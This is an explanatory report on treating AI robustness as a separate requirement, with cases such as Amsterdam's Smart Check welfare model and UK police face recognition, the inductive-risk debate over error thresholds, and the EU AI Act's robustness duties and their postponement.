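*The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) sets out duties for each stage, from choosing a system's objectives to maintaining it. Its nine headings include reliability, fairness and privacy. JSP 936 imposes many of the same duties under the heading of ethics. An organisation can therefore list good engineering practices without making robustness a separate requirement. But if robustness is a separate requirement, a team can fail it however well it does elsewhere, and a particular person has to answer for the failure. Smart Check is an example of where this might matter.

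#### Specification

Officials could make Amsterdam's aim of "fewer investigations" testable by adding figures, such as at most 70 investigations per 1,000 applications, with at least half finding a real problem. These figures are invented, but someone would have to set the actual targets before there were results to defend. The requirement would also name an owner with the authority to stop the project if it missed the targets.

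Requiring teams to choose a criterion should also expose some impossible tasks. A team that wants to detect criminality from faces would have to say what it will check the model's answers against. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* argues that general US rules on whether AI systems work could keep such products off the market without a special law against them.

One objection is that people disagree about what counts as working. Raji and colleagues accept that stakeholders expect different things of a product, but reply that claims about performance are often easier to check than other claims about harm. But performance can still be hard to check. In 2015 the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had sat English exams for others. It classed 58% of 58,459 UK tests as invalid, and the Home Office began cancelling visas. Experts later put the error rate anywhere from 1% to 30%.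 Applied to the invalid results, those rates would mean between about 340 and 10,000 false accusations.

Even with an agreed error rate, the Home Office would have had to decide how many innocent students it could accept losing their visas. A technical requirement cannot settle that value judgement, but it can force officials to make it openly, and to agree on how to measure errors, before they act on the results.

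#### Data

Amsterdam trained Smart Check on past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation worthy". Caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the wider population. To see why this difference matters, suppose a model flags 60% of applications that deserve investigation and 30% of those that do not.

| 1,000 applications | Deserve investigation | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Share of flags that are correct |
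|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix like the training data | 500 | 300 | 150 | 67% |
| Mix like ordinary applicants | 70 | 42 | 279 | 13% |

The model is the same in both rows, but with ordinary applicants it sends 321 people to investigators and is wrong about most of them. Lighthouse Reports suspects that something similar happened in Amsterdam, where the threshold for an investigation seems to have been too low. Raising it could have reduced the number of investigations, but a low threshold would not obviously explain the reversed bias.

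A separate requirement would make someone responsible for checking that the test data resemble the conditions of use, including how often the thing the system looks for occurs. The machine learning researchers Nessler, Doms and Hochreiter go further and call for statistical tests on random samples of data from those conditions.

#### Training

To reduce the bias against people with non-Western nationalities, the city gave some training cases more weight and others less. This helped on the measure the city had chosen, but it widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The *AI Index* found the same pattern across recent studies, in which training techniques meant to improve one property, such as privacy or safety, consistently made others worse. A team therefore needs to repeat all its tests after retraining, not only the one it was trying to pass.

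Assessing robustness also requires exact records. When the city reran part of its analysis for the journalists, it could not reproduce the original split between training and test data. Without that split, it is hard to tell whether a new result comes from a change in the model or in the cases.

#### Release

Measuring performance is of little use if nobody has to act on the measurement. New York's transit authority went ahead with its face recognition programme despite a trial with a reported error rate of 100%. With a release gate, a system cannot go into use until a named person, ideally from outside the team that built it, has confirmed that it meets the criterion.

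A system may need to pass a separate test at each new site. Hundreds of hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Kandikatla and Radeljić report that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of admissions. A hospital could have found this out before relying on the model by first running it silently alongside its doctors. Amsterdam tried out an early version of its own system on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. In the pilot, however, the model completely replaced the ordinary process, so the city had no current cases handled the ordinary way to compare it with.

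Technical success can also become an excuse for a harmful use. If Smart Check had met every target, the welfare recipients on the city's council would still have objected to the project itself. But Amsterdam had by then spent years and hundreds of thousands of euros on it, and good results would have been a powerful argument for carrying on. The best protection is to decide at specification whether the use is acceptable, before much time or money has gone into it. Release should then require approval of both the purpose and the technical performance, so that high accuracy cannot make up for an unacceptable purpose. The people who judge the purpose need as much power to refuse as the engineers have.

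#### Operation

Ordinary software alarms go off when a server stops responding or returns errors, but an AI system can keep responding and be wrong. *Evaluation Blindness* looked at 36 public incidents with verifiable records and found that 19 were silent, meaning no monitoring alert fired. People discovered these through audits, manual reviews or user complaints. The researchers selected incidents with documented harm, so the proportion may differ for smaller failures.

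Someone therefore has to check a sample of outputs regularly, including cases the system did not flag. A system can also change the conditions it works in. Freiesleben and Grote describe a loan model that was fair at first but began to charge marginalised groups higher interest rates after privileged applicants learned how to game it. Tests before release could not have covered this behaviour, because it arose from the model's use.

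Responsibility is often least clear at this stage. The *AI Index* notes that it is uncertain whether developers or the organisations that buy their systems should be responsible for failures. In Las Vegas, police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their face recognition searches in one year. The supplier could have made the software reject bad images, and the police could have followed better rules, so each needed a defined duty. A named reviewer also needs enough authority to do the job. In Idaho, the people who heard appeals against the state's disability support formula said that questioning its results was "beyond my authority and my expertise".

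#### Modification

After an update, a team has to decide whether its old test results still apply. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* discusses a philosophical criterion under which two AI systems are the same only if they perform the same technical function and meet the same set of trustworthiness requirements to the same level. By this criterion, similar code is not enough to make the versions before and after an update the same, because the new version might perform worse, and the team can only find out by measuring it again.

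A separate requirement can list the changes that trigger a retest, such as a new model, new training data, a new group of users or a new location. The list should include changes to settings. If a police force lowers the confidence threshold on its face recognition service from 99% to 80%, it will get more false matches, even though the supplier has not changed the model.

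## Why treat robustness as part of ethics and law?

Test results alone cannot settle how robust a system must be, so someone has to decide. People who place robustness inside ethics and law argue that this decision depends on whom each kind of mistake would hurt and how badly. They also point to laws under which a system's reliability already matters. They worry that a separate technical requirement would leave all these questions to engineers.

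### How much evidence is enough?

The argument goes back to Rudner (1953), who held in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that ethical judgements are part of scientific reasoning itself, as well as affecting which subjects scientists choose to study. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

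Rudner compared two hypotheses from quality control: that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison, and that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. A factory could have equally good evidence for both and still be right to ship the buckles and hold back the drug. He also noted that statisticians have to choose a significance level, often 5%, before they can accept or reject a hypothesis. When there is no effect, a test at that level will still report one about 5% of the time, and statistics alone cannot show that this is the right risk to take.

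In AI assurance, the hypothesis is that a system works well enough for its intended purpose. Freiesleben and Grote reason similarly when they base the tolerance in a robustness claim on how serious the errors would be.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later gave the name *inductive risk* to the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extended the idea to earlier stages of research, because scientists can also be wrong in choosing a method, classifying data or interpreting results. She argued that values can affect how much evidence we ask for, but are not evidence themselves. A hospital's urgent need for a diagnostic tool, for example, is not evidence that the tool works.

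### A screening test with two thresholds

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people for an illness that 100 of them have. Software gives each person a score, and the hospital sends everyone above a threshold for further tests. The hospital is considering two thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people found | 95% | 80% |
| Healthy people cleared | 90% | 98% |
| Ill people missed | 5 | 20 |
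| False alarms | 990 | 198 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 9% | 29% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 98% |

The lower threshold finds 15 more ill people and causes 792 more false alarms, or about 53 for each extra person found. It is probably worth using if early treatment saves lives and the further test is a blood sample, but probably not if the illness rarely troubles anyone and the further test is an operation. So the engineers could know every number in the table exactly and still not know which threshold to use.

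Standard performance measures do not settle which threshold to use, because they disagree. Accuracy favours the higher threshold. But Karaca (2021) points out in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* that accuracy is misleading when an illness is rare and a miss is worse than a false alarm. Software that cleared all 10,000 people would be 99% accurate. Another common measure, Youden's index, adds the share of ill people found to the share of healthy people cleared and subtracts one. It favours the lower threshold, by 0.85 to 0.78. Choosing between these measures means deciding how to weigh misses against false alarms.

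Technical facts narrow the choice of threshold. Nobody should use a threshold that causes both more misses and more false alarms than another, and better software might reduce both. The choice depends on values only when reducing one error means accepting more of the other.

Decision theory makes the weighing explicit. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs $\beta$, and someone has probability $p$ of being ill. Sending that person for tests has an expected cost of $1-p$, and clearing them has an expected cost of $\beta p$. The two are equal at

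$$\tau = \frac{1}{1+\beta}$$

so the hospital should test anyone whose probability of illness is at least $\tau$. In the example, 807 people score between the two thresholds and 15 of them are ill, which is just under 2%. Testing them is worthwhile if a miss is worse than about 53 false alarms. If a miss is only as bad as 20 false alarms, the lower threshold costs the equivalent of 1,090 false alarms and the higher one 598. If it is as bad as 100, the figures are 1,490 and 2,198, and the lower threshold is better.

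*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate* (2026) applies the same formula to deciding whether to offer a donated kidney in the usual order or outside it. In the main results, wrongly leaving the usual order counts as half as bad as wrongly following it, so a kidney stays in the usual order only if the probability that it belongs there is at least two-thirds. The researchers also tried six other ratios. This is useful because readers who weigh the errors differently can see what difference that makes.

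A threshold of one half is not neutral, because it suits a decision only if both errors are equally bad, as *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) explains. Clinical guidelines usually assume that one error is worse. For example, recommendations on colorectal cancer screening imply a higher threshold at ages 76 to 85 than at 50 to 75.

The weights given to different errors can also enter before anyone sets a threshold. Karaca describes a bank that trains a model to sort loan applicants into low and high risk. An adventurous bank might count rejecting a good customer as the worse error, while a cautious one would be more concerned about accepting a bad customer. If each builds its preference into training, the same data will produce two different models. A buyer who receives only the model's yes or no answers cannot undo that choice by moving a threshold.

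### Who bears the errors

The table also doesn't show who the five missed patients are. Suppose 1,000 of the people screened belong to a minority group, and 10 of them are ill. All five missed patients could be in this group. The software would then find every ill person outside the group but only half of those inside it, and the hospital could still truthfully report that the software finds 95% of ill people.

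Something similar happens with real systems. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested the model CheXzero on chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. On 666 X-rays from Stanford, it detected three conditions at least about as well as board-certified radiologists. But its rate of missed illness differed more between groups of patients than the radiologists' rate did. In the largest collection of X-rays, the model wrongly called ill patients healthy more often if they were female, Black or aged 18 to 40, and more often still if they were Black women.

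The researchers also compared miss rates for 48 findings in the Spanish collection. The rates for women and men differed by more than five percentage points for 31 findings, and the rates for patients aged 18 to 40 and patients over 80 differed by more than 20 points for 45. Some of these comparisons involve few images, so the individual gaps are uncertain, but the pattern is too consistent to dismiss.

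A model that uses the same threshold for everyone can still perform worse for some groups. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, an overview of the field, describes a study by Glocker and colleagues that set each model's threshold to give a false alarm rate of 20% across all patients. On pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, performance for Black patients was 10.7–11.6% below the average across groups. Separate thresholds might narrow this gap, but then two patients with the same score could get different answers because of their race. Engineers can calculate the effects of either policy, but they have no special authority to choose between them.

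A system may fail for groups that don't match any category in the records. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) shows that software can find such groups in medical images by looking for similar cases on which a model does badly. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) finds the groups in one set of data and then checks them on separate test cases. As a further check, the researchers added artificial marks to some images to create groups for which they already knew how well the model performed.

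Reliability and fairness therefore share many of their measurements. Suppose a model misses more illness in X-rays from a clinic in a poor district because the clinic's machine is old. An engineer would call this distribution shift and a fairness auditor would call it unequal treatment, but both would start from the same error rates. The two properties still differ, since a model that misses half of all illness in every group is unreliable even though it treats the groups equally.

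### Reliability in the law of armed conflict

Some laws already contain a reliability requirement. The EU's AI Act has an explicit one for high-risk systems, but the law of armed conflict has had a version for much longer. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, prohibits attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. Such weapons are unlawful whatever their users intend. The usual example is Germany's V-2 rocket, which could hit London but not a chosen factory in it.

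Article 36 of the protocol requires states to determine, when they develop or acquire a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it also reviews the legality of its weapons.

When a weapon uses AI to select targets, performance tests become part of the legal evidence. Suppose the weapon almost always distinguishes military lorries from civilian ones in open desert, but is often wrong in towns. To judge whether it can be directed at lawful targets, a reviewer has to ask where the military plans to use it. The reviewer might approve it for the desert and forbid its use in towns. Reviewers assess a weapon in its normal or expected use, much as assurers assess a system against its intended purpose.

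But the law does not provide an acceptance criterion. The treaty sets no maximum error rate, and a weapon is not unlawful merely because it sometimes misses. The review also covers more than reliability, since even a perfectly accurate weapon is unlawful if it causes unnecessary suffering. Approving a weapon does not make every attack with it lawful, because commanders must still protect civilians each time they use it.

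The British defence ethics tool quoted earlier gives project teams some guidance on the missing number. Its card *Measuring Reliability* tells them to balance operational needs against the consequences of failure, which may include deaths and breaches of international law. Where AI replaces people or an established method, it must be at least as reliable as what it replaces. This is a sensible minimum, but it is harder to apply when the two make different kinds of errors. If a system makes half as many errors as soldiers, but more of its errors involve taking civilians for combatants, the total does not show which is better.

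Equality law can also require evidence about a system's performance. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in England ruled that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by not doing enough to check whether its live facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased.

### Value choices that look technical

Critics of a separate technical requirement worry that once robustness belongs to an engineering team, choices about whom to protect will become settings and labels that nobody else examines. Douglas gives an example from before modern AI. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats exposed to dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, and regulators relied on it heavily when setting limits. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency,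 and in 1990 for the paper industry, and counted a different number of tumours each time.

In 1990 the seven pathologists disagreed on how to classify some of the slides, so they voted and counted four votes out of seven as a consensus. If a pathologist treats every borderline growth as harmless, dioxins look safer, and any mistakes may harm the public. Treating them all as cancer could impose unnecessary costs on industry. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally help, but here they could see liver damage from the higher doses under the microscope. Maine relaxed its regulation after the 1990 count.

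The same thing can happen when experts label the images for testing an AI model. If the model clears a patient with a borderline X-ray, its answer counts as right or as a miss depending on whether the experts labelled the image healthy or ill. So the accuracy figure depends on their judgements before anyone compares it with an acceptance criterion. Choosing the test conditions also takes judgement. *Measuring Robustness*, from the same defence tool, asks developers to simulate rare but possible events. They can't simulate all of them, so someone decides which failures are worth looking for.

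A recent example comes from the British police, who use facial recognition to compare pictures of suspects with more than 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the software at a lower threshold. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the laboratory found that searches wrongly returned a match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

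Police chiefs responded by ordering forces to raise the threshold, according to Techdirt's *UK Law Enforcement Pushed Hard To Maintain Access To Deeply Flawed Facial Recognition Tech*. Forces then complained that the more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use the biased one, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm, which it says has no statistically significant bias.

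The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in the week before it published its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), although it was in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The regulator did not know about the choice of threshold, which determined how many innocent people would appear as possible suspects and how unequally this would affect different groups.

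The police made this choice, not the software's engineers, so taking the decision away from engineers is not enough to open it to scrutiny. Giving it to an ethics committee is not enough either, because the members may not know that the software has a threshold. They would need someone who understands how to measure error rates to give them the rates for each group at several thresholds.

### Can values set the criterion and measurement do the rest?

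One reply accepts that values matter but leaves them to the people who use scientific results. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, denied that scientists should accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a scientist tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor who wants to give the vaccine to a child should demand more certainty than a vet who wants to give it to a pet monkey, so no single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" suits both. Jeffrey thought the scientist should report the probability that the batch is safe and let each of them decide.

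Similarly, in assurance, engineers would report a system's error rates at many thresholds, and the hospital would choose which threshold to use. Risk managers already divide the work in a similar way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how an organisation sets its risk criteria during planning and later compares the results with them. The paper also says that developers of the most advanced AI usually do this one risk at a time, and often don't make clear how much total risk they would accept.

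Philosophers still disagree about whether Jeffrey's reply succeeds. Rudner had anticipated it, answering that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, though he admitted that his view faced serious difficulties. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk*, maintains that nobody has refuted Jeffrey, and also defends the philosopher Isaac Levi's objection that deciding how to act requires value judgements but deciding what to believe does not. Brown and Stegenga, in *The Validity of the Argument from Inductive Risk*, conclude that the logic of the modern argument is sound after a small repair, so the dispute is about its premises.

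Levi's distinction is less helpful in assurance than in pure science, because assurance usually ends in an action, such as releasing a system or withholding it. Beliefs about AI can have consequences too. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a challenge in which researchers tried to predict how people's lives would turn out, and the scores suggested that this is hard. If that conclusion is wrong, governments may miss chances to improve their policies. The opposite error, overestimating how well lives can be predicted, could lead them to trust algorithms too much.

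Whatever the answer for science in general, the division of labour resolves much of the dispute about robustness. If the hospital decides to accept at most 10 missed patients and 1,000 false alarms per 10,000 people, the lower threshold in the example passes the test and the higher one fails, regardless of anyone's ethical views. Sterkenburg defends a related distinction in the design of machine learning systems in *Values in Machine Learning* (2025). Developers often choose methods for accuracy, which is a different kind of reason from convenience or fairness, even though all three affect the finished system.

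The division is less clear when the evidence is limited. Suppose the criterion is that a tool must find at least 90% of ill people, and it finds 93 out of 100 in a test. Allowing for chance, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%. If the hospital passes the tool, it risks harming patients, and if it demands more tests, it delays a tool that may work. This is Rudner's problem again. The hospital can deal with it in advance by including the required certainty in the criterion, for example by requiring the whole plausible range to lie above 90%. Finding 930 out of 1,000 would then be enough, because the range would be about 91% to 94%.

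The hospital must also use its test data properly. Grote and colleagues explain that using the same data to choose a model and to estimate its accuracy usually makes the estimate too high. The same applies to choosing a threshold. Here a separate, technically competent check protects the hospital's values, because if the measurement is wrong, patients do not get the protection the hospital chose for them.

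No test can fully justify relying on a system somewhere new. Spelda and Stritecky point out in *Human Induction in Machine Learning* that a good test result carries over only if the new conditions are similar enough to the tested ones, and that people have to assume this similarity. The hospital might be confident that next year's patients will resemble this year's, but less sure about patients in another country. How much doubt it should accept depends on what would happen to patients if it were wrong.

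People may also not know what they want until they see the results. A hospital might set a limit of 10 missed patients, then discover that meeting it would cause 990 false alarms when its clinic can follow up only 500 people. Relaxing the limit could be reasonable, since nobody benefits from a referral that the clinic cannot handle. But it could also be a way of approving a system that should have failed. To tell the difference, someone outside the project needs to see the original limit, the new one, the reasons for the change and how many more ill people the hospital now expects to miss.

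## What does European law require of robustness over a system's life?

The EU's AI Act has an article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, alongside articles on risk management, data and human oversight. That article applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and providers do not have to comply with it yet. In July 2026, less than a month before the high-risk duties were due to start, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

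High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first group has uses that the Act lists because they can do serious harm. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives sorting job applications, scoring exams and keeping transport infrastructure safe as examples. The second group is part of products that EU safety law already regulates closely, such as surgical robots. General-purpose AI models have separate rules.

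If a road authority used the roadside classifier to close a motorway lane whenever a vehicle had stopped there, the system would probably be high-risk, because other drivers could hit a stationary lorry that the classifier had labelled "empty road". The system's provider would meet the duties in roughly the following order.

### Duties before release

The provider first has to settle the system's intended purpose. Under Article 3 of the Act, this depends on what the provider says in its sales material, instructions and technical documentation. If the classifier's brochure shows it working in a snowstorm, the provider will struggle to argue later that snow was outside the intended purpose.

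The provider also has to consider *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, the road authority might leave the classifier running in thick fog because nobody remembers to switch it off. A manual that limits the system to clear weather does not end the provider's responsibility if people will predictably ignore that limit.

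The intended purpose can also affect whether a system is high-risk. Since the 2026 amendment, a component has a safety function if its provider intended it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only adds convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The provider therefore can't avoid the duties by calling the lane-closing software a convenience for traffic controllers.

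Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs through the system's whole life. The provider has to:

- identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
- estimate the risks from intended use and from foreseeable misuse;
- evaluate any further risks that appear in monitoring data after release;
- adopt measures to deal with the risks.

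The drafting on misuse is slightly odd. The step on measures refers only to the risks of intended use, but a later paragraph tells the provider to eliminate or reduce all the risks it has evaluated, as far as technically feasible. The broader wording makes more sense, because a provider would have little reason to estimate the danger from fog if it could then ignore it.

The provider must test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. It can't run its fog tests, find that the classifier is 88% correct at 100 metres, and then make 88% the acceptance criterion. But it could have chosen 85% beforehand, because Article 9 sets no minimum.

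Under Article 10, the data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must also take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of the intended use. A provider that trained the classifier on photographs of Dutch motorways and wants to sell it in northern Sweden must either add photographs of snow-covered roads under a low winter sun or exclude such roads from the intended purpose. This comes close to requiring a written list of operating conditions, although the Act never uses the term "operational design domain".

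The data must also have appropriate statistical properties, including for the groups of people on whom the deployer will use the system. Amsterdam might have had trouble meeting this rule, because suspect cases were far more common in Smart Check's training data than among ordinary applicants.

Article 13 then requires the provider to give deployers, the organisations that use the system, instructions that state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that it tested and that they can expect. The instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels, the maintenance the system needs and, when appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. For the classifier, the provider would give the results in fog as well as the 95% in clear air, and might warn that a misted lens would make them worse. A road authority that reads this can send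 out a patrol when visibility falls below 200 metres. Drivers, who bear the consequences of a mistake, do not receive the instructions.

### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The main duty is in Article 15. It requires the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of a high-risk system to be at "an appropriate level" and to stay there throughout the system's life cycle. So if the classifier met its threshold at release but fell below it two years later because the cameras had aged, its provider could be in breach even if the software had not changed.

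A separate paragraph on robustness requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings, particularly those that come from contact with people or other systems. The provider can use redundancy to achieve this, including backup or fail-safe plans. For the classifier, that might mean a second camera, or a rule that closes the lane when the classifier is unsure. The duty therefore applies to the whole system, so a provider whose model fails in fog might still comply if the rest of the system handles the failure safely.

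The Act covers deliberate attacks in a separate paragraph on cybersecurity, including inputs designed to make the model go wrong and tampering with training data. Computer vision researchers often call resistance to such inputs robustness, so the Act uses the word more narrowly. Under the 2026 amendment, a system that meets the conditions of the EU's separate law on the cybersecurity of digital products also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but its provider must still meet the robustness requirements, for example by making sure the system can deal with fog.

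Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into the system as new inputs. If the classifier learned from its own labels, for instance, an early tendency to mistake grey lorries for empty road could get worse over time.

### Monitoring and reassessment

After release, Article 72 requires the provider to actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, to check whether the system still complies. The provider cannot just wait for complaints, which matters because many AI failures go unnoticed. The duty does not, however, cover the sensitive operational data of police and other law-enforcement bodies. Investigations may need this secrecy, but it means that a company selling face recognition to the police may know less about its product's mistakes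 than a company selling exam-scoring software.

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment under Article 43 after a *substantial modification*, even if it stays with its current user. A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

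A change that the provider planned for in its initial assessment is not a substantial modification. Suppose the classifier's assessment covered monthly retraining, with a minimum of 90% correct at 200 metres after each round. Retraining that met this minimum would not be a substantial modification, but using the classifier to issue fines would be, because that is a new purpose.

Unplanned routine updates are harder to classify, because whether an update needs a new assessment depends on whether it affects compliance, and the provider can't know that without testing the new version. A provider that wants to avoid a new assessment therefore has a reason not to test thoroughly. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, has a chapter on modifications.

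An organisation also takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies another company's high-risk system or gives an ordinary system a new, high-risk purpose. The 2026 amendment lists what the original provider must then give the new one: the technical documentation, details of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

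### A separate duty in a law that protects rights

Robustness is a requirement in its own right under the Act. A provider whose system is not robust enough breaches Article 15 even if its data, documentation and human oversight are excellent and no accident has happened. The "appropriate balance" in Article 9 concerns the measures for fulfilling the requirements and does not let a provider skip a requirement.

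Robustness also does not make a prohibited use legal. The EU AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Outside those exceptions, a system that identified employees' emotions perfectly in any lighting would still be illegal.

However, the provider can't work out how robust its system must be without considering people's rights. The risks it has to manage include risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. Exam-scoring software that fails on unusual handwriting injures nobody, but a disabled student could lose a university place because of it. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, as well as deaths and serious damage to property.

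The Expert Group's 2019 guidelines also treated robustness both as separate from ethics and as part of it, but a developer who failed their checklist faced no formal consequence. Under the AI Act, a large company that breaches the duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Who decides what is "appropriate"?

Article 3 now contains 70 definitions but does not define accuracy or robustness. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act does not define these terms clearly. Article 15 does not specify any of the four parts of Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness: the target, the modifier, the domain and the tolerance. Nessler, Doms and Hochreiter criticised the draft Act for not requiring statistically valid tests of a system's performance.

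Legislators had good reason not to put a number in the law, because no single figure would suit both exam scoring and surgical robots, and any figure would soon be out of date. The Act instead calls on the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate," the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but this does not oblige anyone to produce them.

Article 9 requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" without specifying who judges this. In practice, the first judgement will usually come from the provider, the company that wants to sell the system. For most of the listed uses, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself. Among these uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can need an outside assessor, which the Act calls a notified body. AI in regulated products follows the procedure of the relevant product law, which may also involve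 a notified body. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines how the choice of procedure affects the requirements that assessors have to meet.

A provider can also conclude that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. The provider must document this conclusion before release and register the system, and a national authority can ask to see the reasoning.

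Authorities can overrule the provider after release. These are usually national market surveillance authorities, but the Commission's AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If the provider and the authority disagree, a court will eventually have to decide what "appropriate" means. That could take years, and the first cases will probably concern systems that have already hurt someone.

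Meanwhile, legal scholars are trying to define the word more precisely. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* offers "conceptual tests" for appropriate risk reduction, with controls such as technical robustness in proportion to the risk. A simple test would compare costs with benefits. If a cheap fog sensor could hand control to a human operator whenever visibility fell too low, a provider that left it out would have little excuse. The comparison is harder for rights, because there is no agreed monetary value for the harm of wrongly rejecting a job applicant.

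People who want to keep robustness inside ethics have some reason to be dissatisfied, because the Act requires providers to consider other people's rights but lets them make the first decision about how many errors to accept. Public bodies and some other deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. These assessments could help if providers give deployers error rates they can understand.

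### The position in December 2026

Almost none of these duties binds anyone yet. The main dates are now as follows.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general starting date, which no longer covers the high-risk requirements |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product law already gives equivalent protection, so that some AI Act duties can be limited |
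| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for the listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The monitoring duty has formally applied since August 2026, because it belongs to a different chapter of the Act from the postponed requirements. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so it probably has nothing to apply to until December 2027.

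The European Parliament and Council said the delay was needed mainly because the technical standards were late, as were the national authorities and assessment bodies that would apply the law. Starting on time would have raised costs, especially for small companies that can't afford to guess wrong about what an authority will accept. The argument for delay is strongest for regulated products. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards, but for high-risk AI this works only if the standards, or equivalent Commission specifications, cover all the AI requirements. Without such standards or specifications, manufacturers would have to queue for outside assessors.

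The argument is weaker for the listed uses. Standards make it easier to prove compliance, but even without a standard, a company can test a classifier in fog and tell customers the results. The people whose applications, exams and loans depend on these systems go without the protection for another year.

The exemption for older systems is more worrying because it has no end date for most of them. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt unless its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, not just the units already sold, so a company that sells one copy of its recruitment software in November 2027 can still sell identical copies in 2032 without meeting the high-risk requirements. This rewards companies that release early and then avoid improving their design. Few AI products stay unchanged for long, so the exemption may matter less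 than it seems, but it is hard to reconcile with the amendment's stated aim of not reducing protection.

Machinery no longer falls under the main regime. The Commission must instead write matching AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Aviation also keeps its own system, in which EU rule-makers must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account.

### The missing standards

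The Commission planned for technical standards to turn phrases such as "appropriate level" into something a company could follow. In 2024 the JRC, the Commission's research service, still expected the high-risk duties to start in August 2026, with standards defining how to meet them in practice.

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing these standards through a joint committee. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will review each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, submit it for listing in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity only after that listing. Authorities then assume the company complies unless they have evidence that it does not.

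The draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, is well short of that point. Its comment period closed on 6 January 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's record, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025). The drafts on risk management, CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and cybersecurity, CEN's *prEN 18282*, went out for comment only in May. Publication of the cybersecurity draft is planned for January 2027.

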